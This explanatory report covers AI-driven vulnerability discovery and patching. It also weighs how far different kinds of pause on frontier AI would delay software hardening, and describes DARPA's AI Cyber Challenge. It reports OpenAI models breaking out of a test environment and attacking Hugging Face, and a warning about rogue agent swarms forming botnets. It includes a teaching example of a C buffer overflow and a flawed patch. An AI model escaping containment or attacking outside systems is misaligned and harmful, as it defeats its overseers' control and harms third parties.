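# Automated vulnerability discovery and patching, and how much of it a pause on frontier AI would delay

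## How software flaws are found and fixed, and what a pause on AI would stop

Automated vulnerability discovery and patching is the use of programs to find security flaws in software, confirm that they are real, and repair them. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner did not intend. Programs have helped people look for such flaws for decades, but people did most of the confirming and nearly all of the repairing. That has changed quickly. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence, reports that by October 2025 AI systems had found, confirmed and fixed vulnerabilities in real software without human intervention. The wider aim, which engineers call hardening, is to remove vulnerabilities from software in use by repairing it, rewriting it or proving parts of it correct.

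Over the same period, more people have called for a pause, meaning a halt or deliberate slowing of work on more capable AI models. One objection is that a pause would delay the hardening of software, leaving hospitals, banks and power grids on vulnerable code for longer. The strength of this objection depends on how flaws are fixed and on what a pause would stop, which varies because people use the word for several different measures.

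### The life of one flaw

Take an invented example, a small server in the programming language C that greets whoever connects to it:

```c
void greet(const char *input) {
    char name[16];
    strcpy(name, input);
    printf("Hello, %s\n", name);
}
```

The second line sets aside 16 bytes of memory, called a buffer, for the visitor's name. The third line copies the name into it using `strcpy`, which keeps copying until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end of a text in C, without checking how much room there is. A 40-letter name takes 41 bytes, including the zero byte, so the last 25 overwrite whatever memory comes after the buffer. On many machines that memory includes the address where the processor should resume once `greet` has finished. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can make the processor resume at a different address and, after getting round the protections in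 modern compilers and operating systems, may take over the server.

This is a failure of memory safety, the property that a program cannot read or write memory it should not. C and C++ do not guarantee it, so some engineers want to translate old C code into Rust, a newer language whose safe part does.

The first step is discovery, when somebody notices the unchecked copy. From then until a fix exists, the flaw is called a zero-day. Usually there is no fix because the software's owner does not know about the flaw. Older research that Lbath and colleagues cite found that attacks using zero-days went on for 312 days on average before disclosure.

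At this point the finder only suspects a flaw. Another part of the server might cut every name to 15 letters before `greet` receives it, which would make the flaw impossible to trigger. A proof of vulnerability is an input or procedure that shows the flaw is real by triggering it, in this case a network request with a 40-letter name that crashes the server.

The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainer, the person (often a volunteer) who reviews and releases changes to an open-source project. Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, the finder reports privately and waits, commonly 90 days, before publishing. The custom is based on the assumption that discovery is scarce, so nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. One estimate in the survey by Lbath and colleagues is that outsiders rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. That assumption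 looks weaker now. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language behind much of the web, within six weeks, and attackers began trying to exploit it before the agreed silence ended. A disclosed flaw normally receives a CVE record, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. The catalogue has gained more than 300,000 records since 2018.

Next the maintainer needs a patch, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. Here is a tempting one, to go just before the copy:

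```c
if (strlen(input) > 16) return;
```

The patch is still wrong, even though the 40-letter name no longer crashes the program and the proof of vulnerability no longer works. A name of exactly 16 letters takes 17 bytes with its end marker, so one byte is still written past the end of the buffer. The patch should have rejected any name of 16 letters or more. Mistakes like this are why Lbath and colleagues count a patch as correct only if it removes the root cause and leaves the software working. Defeating the proof and passing the project's own tests is a minimum. In one study they cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the vulnerability.

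The maintainer then releases a new version containing the patch, which protects a machine only once it is installed there. If the greeting code is in a library, every product with a copy of the library needs its own update first. In large organisations, a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90% of computers. This delay has become more dangerous, because a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, used public patches to write working attacks on browser engines within hours.

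### Fuzzers, auditors and agents

Before AI agents, the main automated tool for finding flaws was the fuzzer, which tests a program with large numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. A good fuzzer keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code and varies them further, millions of times. It would probably break `greet` in seconds, provided somebody had first written the small adapter that feeds data to it. It would struggle if the server read a name only after a valid password and a correct checksum, since random changes almost never produce either. Static analysers search the code for suspicious patterns without running it. They can flag every `strcpy` in a project, including the many that are harmless.

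Both produce long lists of candidates, and people had to decide which ones mattered, prove them, and write the repairs. Human auditors also read code directly to look for flaws that can't be found without understanding what the program is for. By 2021 OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects, had reported 23,907 bugs, and maintainers had fixed 71% of them within 90 days. Project Zero, Google's team of expert researchers, reported 376 between 2019 and 2021, and owners fixed 93%. The fix rates are a poor guide to which method is better, because the two groups of reports covered different sorts of bug and went to different sorts of owner. But the difference in volume does show how little expert attention was available.

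An AI agent is a language model plus a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Given the greeting server, an agent can read the source, which a fuzzer does not do, notice that nothing limits the length of `input`, and trace the callers of `greet` to see whether a stranger could reach it. It can then write the 40-letter request, run it, and either read the crash report or try again if nothing happened. It can also draft a patch and try to break it with a 16-letter name. The harness matters a good deal because it determines which files the model can read, how many attempts it gets, and whether a claimed crash has to happen on a real machine before it is reported.

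Lbath and colleagues grade such systems on a six-level scale borrowed from self-driving cars. In 2024 most were at A2, where a model carries out specific steps in a pipeline that people designed, such as writing the adapter for a fuzzer. At A4 an agent completes the task on a given target without human intervention, and at A5 it also chooses its targets. A system qualifies for a level only if most of its results hold up. By 2025 a growing number of systems, including the entrants in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, were finding and patching flaws in open-source projects, and by October of that year agents had reached A4 for each task. The evidence is weakest for repair, where much of it comes from the systems' own developers.

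### Four things that people call a pause

A pause on AI most plainly means a halt to training more capable models. In October 2025, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support; the AI Safety Newsletter carried the text. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models, the most capable at a given date, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI's leaders propose a softer variant, limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but say they must keep building smarter AI.

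OpenAI provided a small real example of a pause in 2026. After its models broke out of a test environment that July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The measures it listed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) applied to training and to its own research computers, and none of them took a released model away from customers. The pause did not stop new releases for long either. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), about two weeks after OpenAI described the measures.

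Under a halt on training, defenders would lose whatever the next model would have added. They would still have today's models, and they could keep improving the harness, buy more computing power and hire more reviewers.

Slowing automated AI research is a narrower measure. It is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing and training their successors, and each generation builds the next one faster. A limit on that work would slow the arrival of better models without necessarily stopping it, and today's models would again stay available. However, a badly drafted rule might also restrict work on ordinary software, because an agent that can edit training code can also edit a C library.

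An access restriction limits who may use an existing model. It can be imposed without pausing development, and it can take tools away from defenders immediately. Anthropic imposed one when it confined Mythos Preview to partners. In the summer of 2026, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and OpenAI had to split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. When access is limited to partners, a large software company on the list keeps its tools, while a volunteer maintainer may have to wait. The wait is probably months, since open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, tend to match the security scores of closed models about eight months later. Once thousands of people have downloaded an open-weight model,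 nobody can easily recall it.

Finally, a pause could mean a limit on the computing power used to run models. Defenders would keep the models but could use them less, and searching a large codebase takes many runs. Shortages of computing power already restrict use without any rule. When demand for Astra strained OpenAI's capacity in September 2026, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier, as Siddiqui reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Safeguards also take up capacity, and OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A halt on training might instead free up capacity, since companies could use some of the idle chips to run existing models.

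### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

Much of the confusion about the word concerned *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. Its signatories warn that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that each company and country is under heavy competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They ask only that the US government support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Of the four measures, this is closest to a slowdown of automated research, though for now the signatories want the means to carry one out.

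The statement had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 on August 2, according to Willison (2026). The signatories include Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduced an early tally in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI lab DeepMind.

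Signing the text did not amount to asking for an immediate stop, though some news coverage blurred this, including a CNN wire story that ABC11 ran as *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The signatories' individual views vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", while Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Critics asked why China would wait if American labs held back, and why executives who feared the pace did not stop. The text's line about competitive pressure partly addresses both objections, but the text offers no mechanism.

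The signatories say they want the option to buy time partly to "develop security measures", so hardening is cited both as something a pause would make time for and as something it would delay. Both could be true of different parts of the work. A halt on training would leave defenders with the models they have, and an agent that can already find the unchecked copy in `greet` would go on finding others like it. How much a pause would delay depends on how much of the hardening expected over the next few years needs better models than those that exist.

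## Three views of what a pause would cost defenders

Security specialists disagree about how much of the coming hardening of software needs better models, and few have written about a pause. Most were writing about export controls, one company's programme, or the workload of volunteer maintainers, so applying their arguments to a pause in training new models takes some care. Some think that software would be left exposed without better models, some that defenders already have more findings than they can handle, and some that slower frontier progress would let defenders catch up on fixes.

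### The lost-tools argument

1. More capable models find and fix vulnerabilities that weaker models cannot.
2. Attackers will get models of similar strength anyway, from foreign developers or by downloading open weights.
3. Defenders gain more than attackers from the same model, because they control the code and can repair it before release.
4. Therefore each month that defenders go without the better model leaves critical software exposed for longer than necessary.

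The best-known version is *On Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, a June 2026 open letter led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook. The signatories asked the US commerce secretary and the national cyber director to lift the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported 42 signatures, and SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access* reported more than 100.

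The signatories accepted that Anthropic's models can find flaws and write working exploits, but argued that other models can too. They named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7, and said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. They thought the Chinese government probably had stronger, unpublished systems. They argued that the controls therefore took the best tools away from defenders without hindering attackers, which they called unilateral disarmament. They disagreed on whether government should regulate AI, but agreed that any controls should rest on scientific evaluation and open rule-making.

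Losing Fable 5 would set defenders back much only if Anthropic's models can do something that GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7 can't, since otherwise defenders could switch to one of those. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos described such a difference. He said that nobody could hand Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel and ask for all the security bugs, and that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains. But that ability is worth more to an attacker than to a maintainer, who rarely needs a complete attack chain because a proof of vulnerability is usually enough to justify a fix.

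Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's bug bounty programme and signed the letter, had a more technical objection. Anthropic had shown her the research paper that prompted the controls. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted ones, and asked the models to review it for security issues, but Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned the answers into scripts that test the patches. According to iTnews, Moussouris argued that no developer can remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. The greeting server shows why, because the obvious test of a repair to `greet`, sending it a 40-letter name, is also the first step of an attack.

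Security researcher Joshua Saxe makes the fullest case that defenders gain more in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026). He points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, own far more processors, and can search their software before they release it. He argues that defenders also have good reason to adopt AI quickly because they are already losing, while skilled attackers have less reason to because they can get into any organisation they want by traditional means. Attackers also have little use for closed models that a company monitors when they can strip the safety training from open ones. Saxe adds that AI tools for deceiving people had been around for a few years without transforming attackers' operations. That is fair evidence about earlier models, but it can't settle what stronger ones would do.

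Saxe also lists the weaknesses that let attackers into most networks, including exposed administration pages, missing multi-factor authentication and outdated software with known flaws. A defender could fix nearly all of these without a better model. His case for wide access is strong, but defenders could still get much of the benefit he describes if training halted.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, shares the worry about attackers but draws a milder conclusion. Its *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already has such capabilities or will reach them in slightly less than a year. CSIS's analysts want organisations to harden their systems within months, but they also support a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release, so they evidently think a short delay can be worth the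 setback to defenders.

These authors were all writing about existing models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to a pause itself in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He writes that a pause could do harm by prolonging exposure to dangers from AI already developed, which more advanced AI might have helped to reduce. His point is about dangers in general, and vulnerable software is an obvious example. The argument holds only if better models reduce danger faster than they add to it, and a model that finds deeper flaws for a maintainer will also find them for anyone else who gets hold of it.

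### The backlog argument

1. Models already in use find vulnerabilities faster than people can confirm them, repair them and release the fixes.
2. A fix protects nobody until it is installed, so the slowest human step sets the pace of hardening.
3. A stronger model would mostly add to the queue.
4. Therefore a pause would postpone little.

The most careful version is economic. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use "bugonomics" for the costs and incentives of finding, proving and fixing security flaws. They divide the cost of a defensive campaign into five parts: generating candidate reports, validating them, establishing how serious they are, preparing a patch with tests, and the maintainer's own work of reviewing and shipping it. If a project needs no separate study of severity, the cost of one accepted fix is

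cost per accepted fix = (generation + validation + patch preparation + maintainer review) ÷ (number of reports × share that are genuine)

Language models have made generation much easier. The other parts depend largely on people's time, and in open source much of that time is unpaid.

Pesoli and colleagues apply the model to Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, scanned nearly 6,000 of the browser's C++ files over two weeks. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, accepted 22 of them (about one in five) as vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not publish the cost, so the three researchers assume $5,000 to $20,000 for Claude and its harness. They also assume that an expert paid $100 to $250 an hour needs half an hour to two hours to check each report, so checking all 112 would cost $5,600 to $56,000.

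At the middle of those ranges, the search costs about $570 per accepted vulnerability and the checking about $1,110. A new model that made the search free would cut the combined cost by only a third, and somebody would still have to prepare, review and ship 22 fixes. Pesoli and colleagues stress that these figures are rough and meant for orientation, but they show why a cheaper search need not lead to many more repairs.

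The backlog argument is weakest where a better model would reduce the work people have to do. In the same example, if half of the new model's reports were genuine instead of a fifth, people would check 44 reports rather than 112 to confirm the same 22 vulnerabilities, and the cost of checking would fall from about $1,110 to $440 per vulnerability. A model that wrote patches a maintainer could accept after a short look would save still more. Pesoli and colleagues expect that future systems may shorten some of the later stages substantially. Better models could therefore help defenders even with today's human bottleneck, mainly by saving people's time on checking and repair, and much less by finding more candidates.

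In *Should you care about an “AI slowdown?”*, David Bianco (2026) of Talos, Cisco's threat research group, applies the argument to a slowdown and expects little effect on cybersecurity. He thinks the newest models bring only incremental gains in this field, and that defenders already lag in using the ones they have. Practically every recent model, he writes, can find an uncomfortable number of vulnerabilities in old code. He would put the effort into better harnesses and into basics such as knowing which machines an organisation owns and limiting what each user can reach. This is a practitioner's judgement in a newsletter, and it depends mainly on the claim that gains have become incremental, for which Bianco offers no measurements.

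The security writer Bruce Schneier adds two points to the case. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he commented on the programme in which Anthropic's partners search their own software with Mythos Preview. He observed that the programme was finding many vulnerabilities and that almost none had a patch, and he flatly denied that Mythos was better at finding them than other models. The patching shortfall is real, but some of it was bound to be a matter of timing, because Schneier was writing in June, about two months after the programme began and inside the usual 90-day disclosure period. He gave no comparison to support his denial that Mythos was better, and he complained that Anthropic had not released the data that would allow one.

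People can hold parts of both arguments. In March 2026, three months before he led the letter against export controls, Stamos and two other security leaders told CyberScoop that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). The two positions are compatible if attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it while defenders still have to repair it. In that case, a defender might want the best model because the queue of repairs is long and the model could help decide which flaws to fix first.

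### The catch-up argument

1. A new capability reaches attackers some months after a leading developer first builds it.
2. Defenders need longer than that to repair what the capability exposes.
3. Slower development gives them more time before the next jump in capability.
4. Defenders would spend that time fixing things.
5. Therefore a slower frontier leaves software in better condition when stronger models spread.

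After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to allow "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He did not say how long that would take or which software he had in mind.

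*Pacing the Frontier* uses the phrase "security measures" loosely. It could mean repairing hospital software, stopping AI models from escaping a test environment, or guarding the models against theft. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, objected to the phrase for a different reason. In remarks that thezvi reproduced, he asked what good security measures would be against machines that improve themselves, and called them utterly futile once that process starts in earnest. Soares wants AI development to slow far more than most signatories do, and his reasons do not include hardening ordinary software.

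Anthropic's chief executive also wants more time, but he would use an extra year or two mostly for alignment, meaning research to make models behave as intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that within six to twelve months a swarm of badly behaved AI agents might take over much of the internet by turning its computers into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. Hardening would help against that. He also says that pacing does not mean halting training. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable but still asked for a slower pace. The same essay describes carefully built AI as likely to be among the best tools for defence against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. People who fear that a pause would deprive defenders of tools share that premise.

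Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) give the most developed account of what defenders should do with extra time. In *Beyond Glasswing*, they defend giving trusted defenders access to a dangerous new model first. They call the resulting head start an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a capability and its general availability. They compare it to the Covid-19 lockdowns, which gained time but did not cure anyone. China kept infections low for two years but did too little in that time to vaccinate its elderly, and it suffered a wave of deaths when it reopened.

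Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the buffer is wasted unless somebody chooses which defenders to help first, turns the models into tools those defenders can run, and sends engineers to install them. Hospitals, water utilities and port authorities have old systems and few security staff. Access to a model does little for a water utility if nobody there can supervise it. They also list drawbacks to holding a model back: society waits longer for its benefits, outsiders can't check the developer's claims, and organisations outside the trusted group fall behind. Whether extra time helps defenders therefore depends on money and staff as well as the pace of AI, and Ee and Kraprayoon do not expect markets alone to supply enough money or staff.

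On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies made a similar appeal in an open letter, which warned that the time to prepare was shrinking, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, published by OpenAI as *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, describes a "defenders' window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread and sophisticated. The signatories ask every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an ongoing incident, and to put other safeguards around systems that it can't patch without disrupting essential services. They also ask governments to fund defence where staff and budgets are short, and AI companies to provide model access, money and hands-on help.

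The signatories want vulnerabilities fixed faster, but they do not ask for slower AI development. They even call the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities a possible net positive, because no single company should control the future. Their letter does support the idea that defenders are short of time. Several signatories also sell the models they want defenders to use. Their advice to use capable, cheaper models for broad coverage and save frontier models for the hardest problems is more informative, because it fits poorly with that commercial interest. If this advice is right, much of the early repair work does not need the newest model.

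Another objection to a pause is that rivals would not wait. If only some developers slow down, defenders who rely on those developers may end up with less time. John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar in *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* that company or national restrictions will struggle to hold until the United States, China and the leading developers negotiate together. President Trump has said he wants to keep the American lead, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering.

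### What carries over from access restrictions to a pause

Saxe, Ee and Kraprayoon, and Stamos and his fellow signatories argue about access. Pesoli and colleagues also discuss access, and favour giving it widely to verified defenders. Bostrom writes about a pause. Bianco, Altman, Amodei and *Pacing the Frontier* discuss slowing development or preparing to slow it. Schneier, the CSIS analysts and the August letter don't discuss a pause or a slowdown, but their evidence is relevant to both.

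An access restriction and a pause affect the gap between defenders and attackers differently. The June export controls took a finished model from defenders while attackers kept comparable ones. If a halt binds every developer, the stronger model does not exist, so the claim that attackers will get it anyway fails for as long as the halt holds. A theft or a secret project could still break the halt, but that is an argument about enforcement, which the June signatories did not need to make.

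The case for managed access does not fully apply to a pause either. Ee and Kraprayoon want defenders to have a model that attackers lack. A pause does not create that advantage and may even reduce the one defenders have, because open-weight developers can catch up while frontier development is paused.

A hypothetical timetable shows how a pause could help or hurt defenders. Suppose a company would give defenders a stronger model in month 6, and an open-weight equivalent would follow after the usual eight months, in month 14. If every developer pauses for a year, those dates move to months 18 and 26. Defenders keep their eight-month lead with the new model, and they have 26 months rather than 14 to make repairs with existing models before attackers can download something stronger. But if open-weight developers ignore the pause and release their model in month 14, attackers get it four months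 before the defenders who wait until month 18. The gap might be smaller, since open-weight developers learn partly from frontier models and a pause could slow them too.

Even on the favourable timetable, flaws that only the stronger model could find stay in the software for another year, and an attacker who already knows one can keep using it. The number of such flaws and the amount of repair work defenders could finish in the meantime are empirical questions.

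### Five points on which the arguments part

1. Does finding more flaws depend on newer models? People who fear losing tools need the answer to be yes, at least for flaws that matter. Bianco thinks the gains are now small, and Schneier denies that Mythos had an edge at all. A fair test would give old and new models the same harness, code and budget. Without that, a better harness or a larger budget can pass for a better model.

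2. Do AI-written patches hold up? If they do, the human queue shortens and a large part of the backlog argument goes with it. If they improve mainly with each new model, a pause would postpone relief at the very stage where defenders are slowest. Ee and Kraprayoon judge current AI much better at finding flaws than at developing patches. Pesoli and colleagues add that a maintainer can review one subtle change by hand, but that a hundred of them create a problem of comprehension. They want each patch to arrive with an explanation of what it changes and a test that shows it works.

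3. How much can people fix, and could they fix more without better models? The backlog argument treats human capacity as nearly fixed over the length of a pause. Those who hope to catch up expect it to grow with money, staff and better use of current tools. Pesoli and colleagues suggest one way to raise it. Companies that depend on open-source code could validate findings and prepare patches at their own expense before they send anything to a maintainer.

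4. Does the supply of flaws run out? If software holds a limited stock that today's models can mostly reach, defenders could use a pause to work through it. If each stronger model reveals another layer, a pause only puts off the next round. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, borrows a comparison from the security researcher Halvar Flake, who likens the search to fishing in a murky lake: when the catch falls off, the lake may be empty or the angler may need a net. Some flaws can't be seen in the code at all, Saxe adds, because they depend on rules that nobody wrote down, such as which hospital staff may read a patient's record.

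5. Does rewriting old software need better models? Translation into a memory-safe language can remove a whole class of flaws without anyone finding them one at a time, so this may be the largest benefit that a pause could postpone. Ellis (2026), in *Dichotomies*, believes that AI could rewrite much of today's deployed software within 18 months if it keeps improving at its current rate, but not that anyone could put the results into practice in that time. If he is right about the technology, a halt on training might delay the rewriting itself. If he is also right about adoption, much of the new code would have spent those months waiting to go into use anyway.

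## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

In the AI Cyber Challenge, AI systems had to find and repair flaws planted in copies of real software, without human help. Planting the flaws meant the organisers could measure what share of them each system found, which is hard to do otherwise because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. In its forerunner, the Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016, automated systems attacked and defended specially written programs on an artificial platform with only seven operating-system functions, as Team Atlanta, the winner of the newer contest, points out.

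### Rules and scoring

Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in the summer of 2025. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the final from the organisers' database, the teams' code and discussions with all seven finalists. The final lasted about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 in credits for language models. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated patching, teams could not intervene once their systems were running.

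Each task gave the systems the source code of a real open-source project in C or Java. In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, the systems had to search the whole project, as a maintainer might before a release, and in the other 32 they had to check one proposed change. The 24 projects ranged in size from libexif, a photo metadata reader with 16,000 lines of code, to Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Experts wrote most of them from scratch, modelled on old flaws, so that a language model couldn't recall the fix from its training data. Systems could also score by finding real flaws that hadn't been planted.

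A flaw counted only if an input could crash the program through one of the fuzzing adapters that the organisers supplied. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out four ways to earn points:

- A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points.
- A patch earned up to 6.
- An assessment earned up to 1, for correctly judging whether a static analyser's warning described a real flaw.
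- A bundle earned up to 7, for correctly linking a proof, a patch and a warning about the same flaw. One wrong link turned the bundle's points negative.

Proofs, patches and assessments lost value as time passed, down to half at the deadline. The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each task by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with nine accurate submissions in ten lost almost nothing, and a team with only half lost about 6%. Real maintainers would be less forgiving, because they would have to read the wrong half before they could discard it.

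The test for patches was stricter. A patch had to stop every known proof of the flaw, including proofs from rival teams and the organisers, and the program still had to pass its functional tests. The faulty repair to `greet` would have failed as soon as another team submitted a name of exactly 16 letters. The organisers also checked patches by hand after the final.

### From source code to a tested patch

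The seven systems differed a good deal, but most followed a similar sequence of steps. Suppose again that the greeting server calls `greet` only after a valid password and a correct checksum.

Each system first decided where to look for vulnerabilities. Wireshark alone came with 47 adapters, and building them used enough disk space and memory to make some systems fail. Five teams used language models, often alongside static analysers, to list suspicious places in the code and discard the least likely ones. When the task was to examine a proposed change, most systems focused on the changed lines and the surrounding code.

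Fuzzing started in parallel. Six teams had a language model create the fuzzer's starting inputs, usually by writing short Python scripts to generate them. For the greeting server, the script would put the password first, calculate the checksum and add a name, and the fuzzer could then vary the name. If the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, some systems had an agent read the condition blocking it and write an input to get past that condition.

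When an input crashes the program, the system runs it again to confirm the crash and compares the crash with earlier ones, since a thousand inputs may trigger the same flaw. In the final, some systems got this step wrong on a flaw planted in systemd, which starts up most Linux machines. The flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each input submitted as proof up to 100 times, but systems that ran this one only once threw away a valid proof.

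A patching agent then receives the crash report, looks for the root cause and edits the code. The system rebuilds the program, replays the proofs and usually runs the project's own tests. If any of these steps fails, the agent tries again with the error messages. Some teams also asked a language model to judge the repair, or fuzzed the patched program for a few minutes. Four teams calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all their proofs, because every surplus patch counted as an inaccurate submission.

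### Fuzzing first or the language model first

42-b3yond-6ug, a university team, built its system around fuzzing and conventional program analysis, and gave language models supporting jobs in discovery, such as writing starting inputs. *AI Cyber Challenge and Theori's RoboDuck* (Theori, 2025) describes nearly the reverse approach by a security company, in which language models could find a flaw and prove it without any fuzzing, and fuzzers ran as a backup. Theori chose this design partly because the system would get better "for free" as models improved.

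Theori's main difficulty was false alarms. About 99.9% of its static analyser's warnings were false, and language models reading the code, one function at a time or several files together, also raised many false alarms. The system therefore filtered warnings in two stages. A quick query costing about $0.001 scored each warning on how likely it was to be real. An agent then investigated the top fifth at about $0.50 each. For 10,000 warnings, this would cost $10 for the scoring and $1,000 for the investigations, compared with $5,000 to investigate everything. However, this route would miss any real flaw that scored outside the top fifth.

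For each surviving warning, agents running on three models raced to write an input that would trigger the flaw. A patching agent started at the same time, before anyone knew whether the flaw was real, and the system tested its patch against each input that triggered the flaw. Theori also fed the agents' unsuccessful inputs to the fuzzers, which sometimes produced a crash from them before the agents did.

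42-b3yond-6ug's fuzzing-led system did better on C, and Theori's model-led system did better on Java. After accuracy penalties, 42-b3yond-6ug earned 49.1 points for proofs in C and 21.1 in Java, while Theori earned 22.7 in C and 31.6 in Java, the best Java result of any team. The C comparison is unfair to Theori because its system stopped working partway through the final and may have had trouble with Wireshark. Nearly all the Java flaws came up in the first two of the seven phases, when most systems were still running, so the Java scores are a better measure of the designs.

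Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary fuzzers on the planted flaws for up to six hours at a time, with 16 processor cores for each relevant adapter. The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, partly because Java programs tend to expect input with a complex structure, such as XML. Together, the finalists found 22 flaws that these fuzzers missed. Language models probably explain most of these finds, since one team, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, added nothing else to ordinary fuzzing and still found several of the 22. But 15 of the 22 were in tasks where the system could tell from the proposed change roughly where to look.

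### Results of the final

DARPA announced the results on August 8 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. They also found 18 real flaws and patched 11, all in Java. They patched none of the six real flaws in C, one of which maintainers had independently found and fixed.

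DARPA's release reports that the teams found 86% of the planted flaws and patched 68%. CyberScoop's coverage at the time gave 77% and 61%, as did *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the prize-giving slides by DARPA's programme manager, Andrew Carney. Both sets of percentages use the same counts, 54 found and 43 patched. The lower percentages are based on 70 planted flaws, the organisers' original total, which they later corrected to 63, according to an editor's note on the release. The release also describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the teams found, but it is a share of all 63, and 43 is 80% of the 54 found.

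Carney's slides give this scoreboard, with points for proofs and patches before accuracy penalties:

| Team | Final score | Proofs | Patches | Accurate submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.7 | 171.1 | 91% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.5 | 101.2 | 89% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 58.1 | 110.3 | 44% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54.8 | 77.6 | 54% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.9 | 54.3 | 95% |
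| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.4 | 14.2 | 89% |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 43% |

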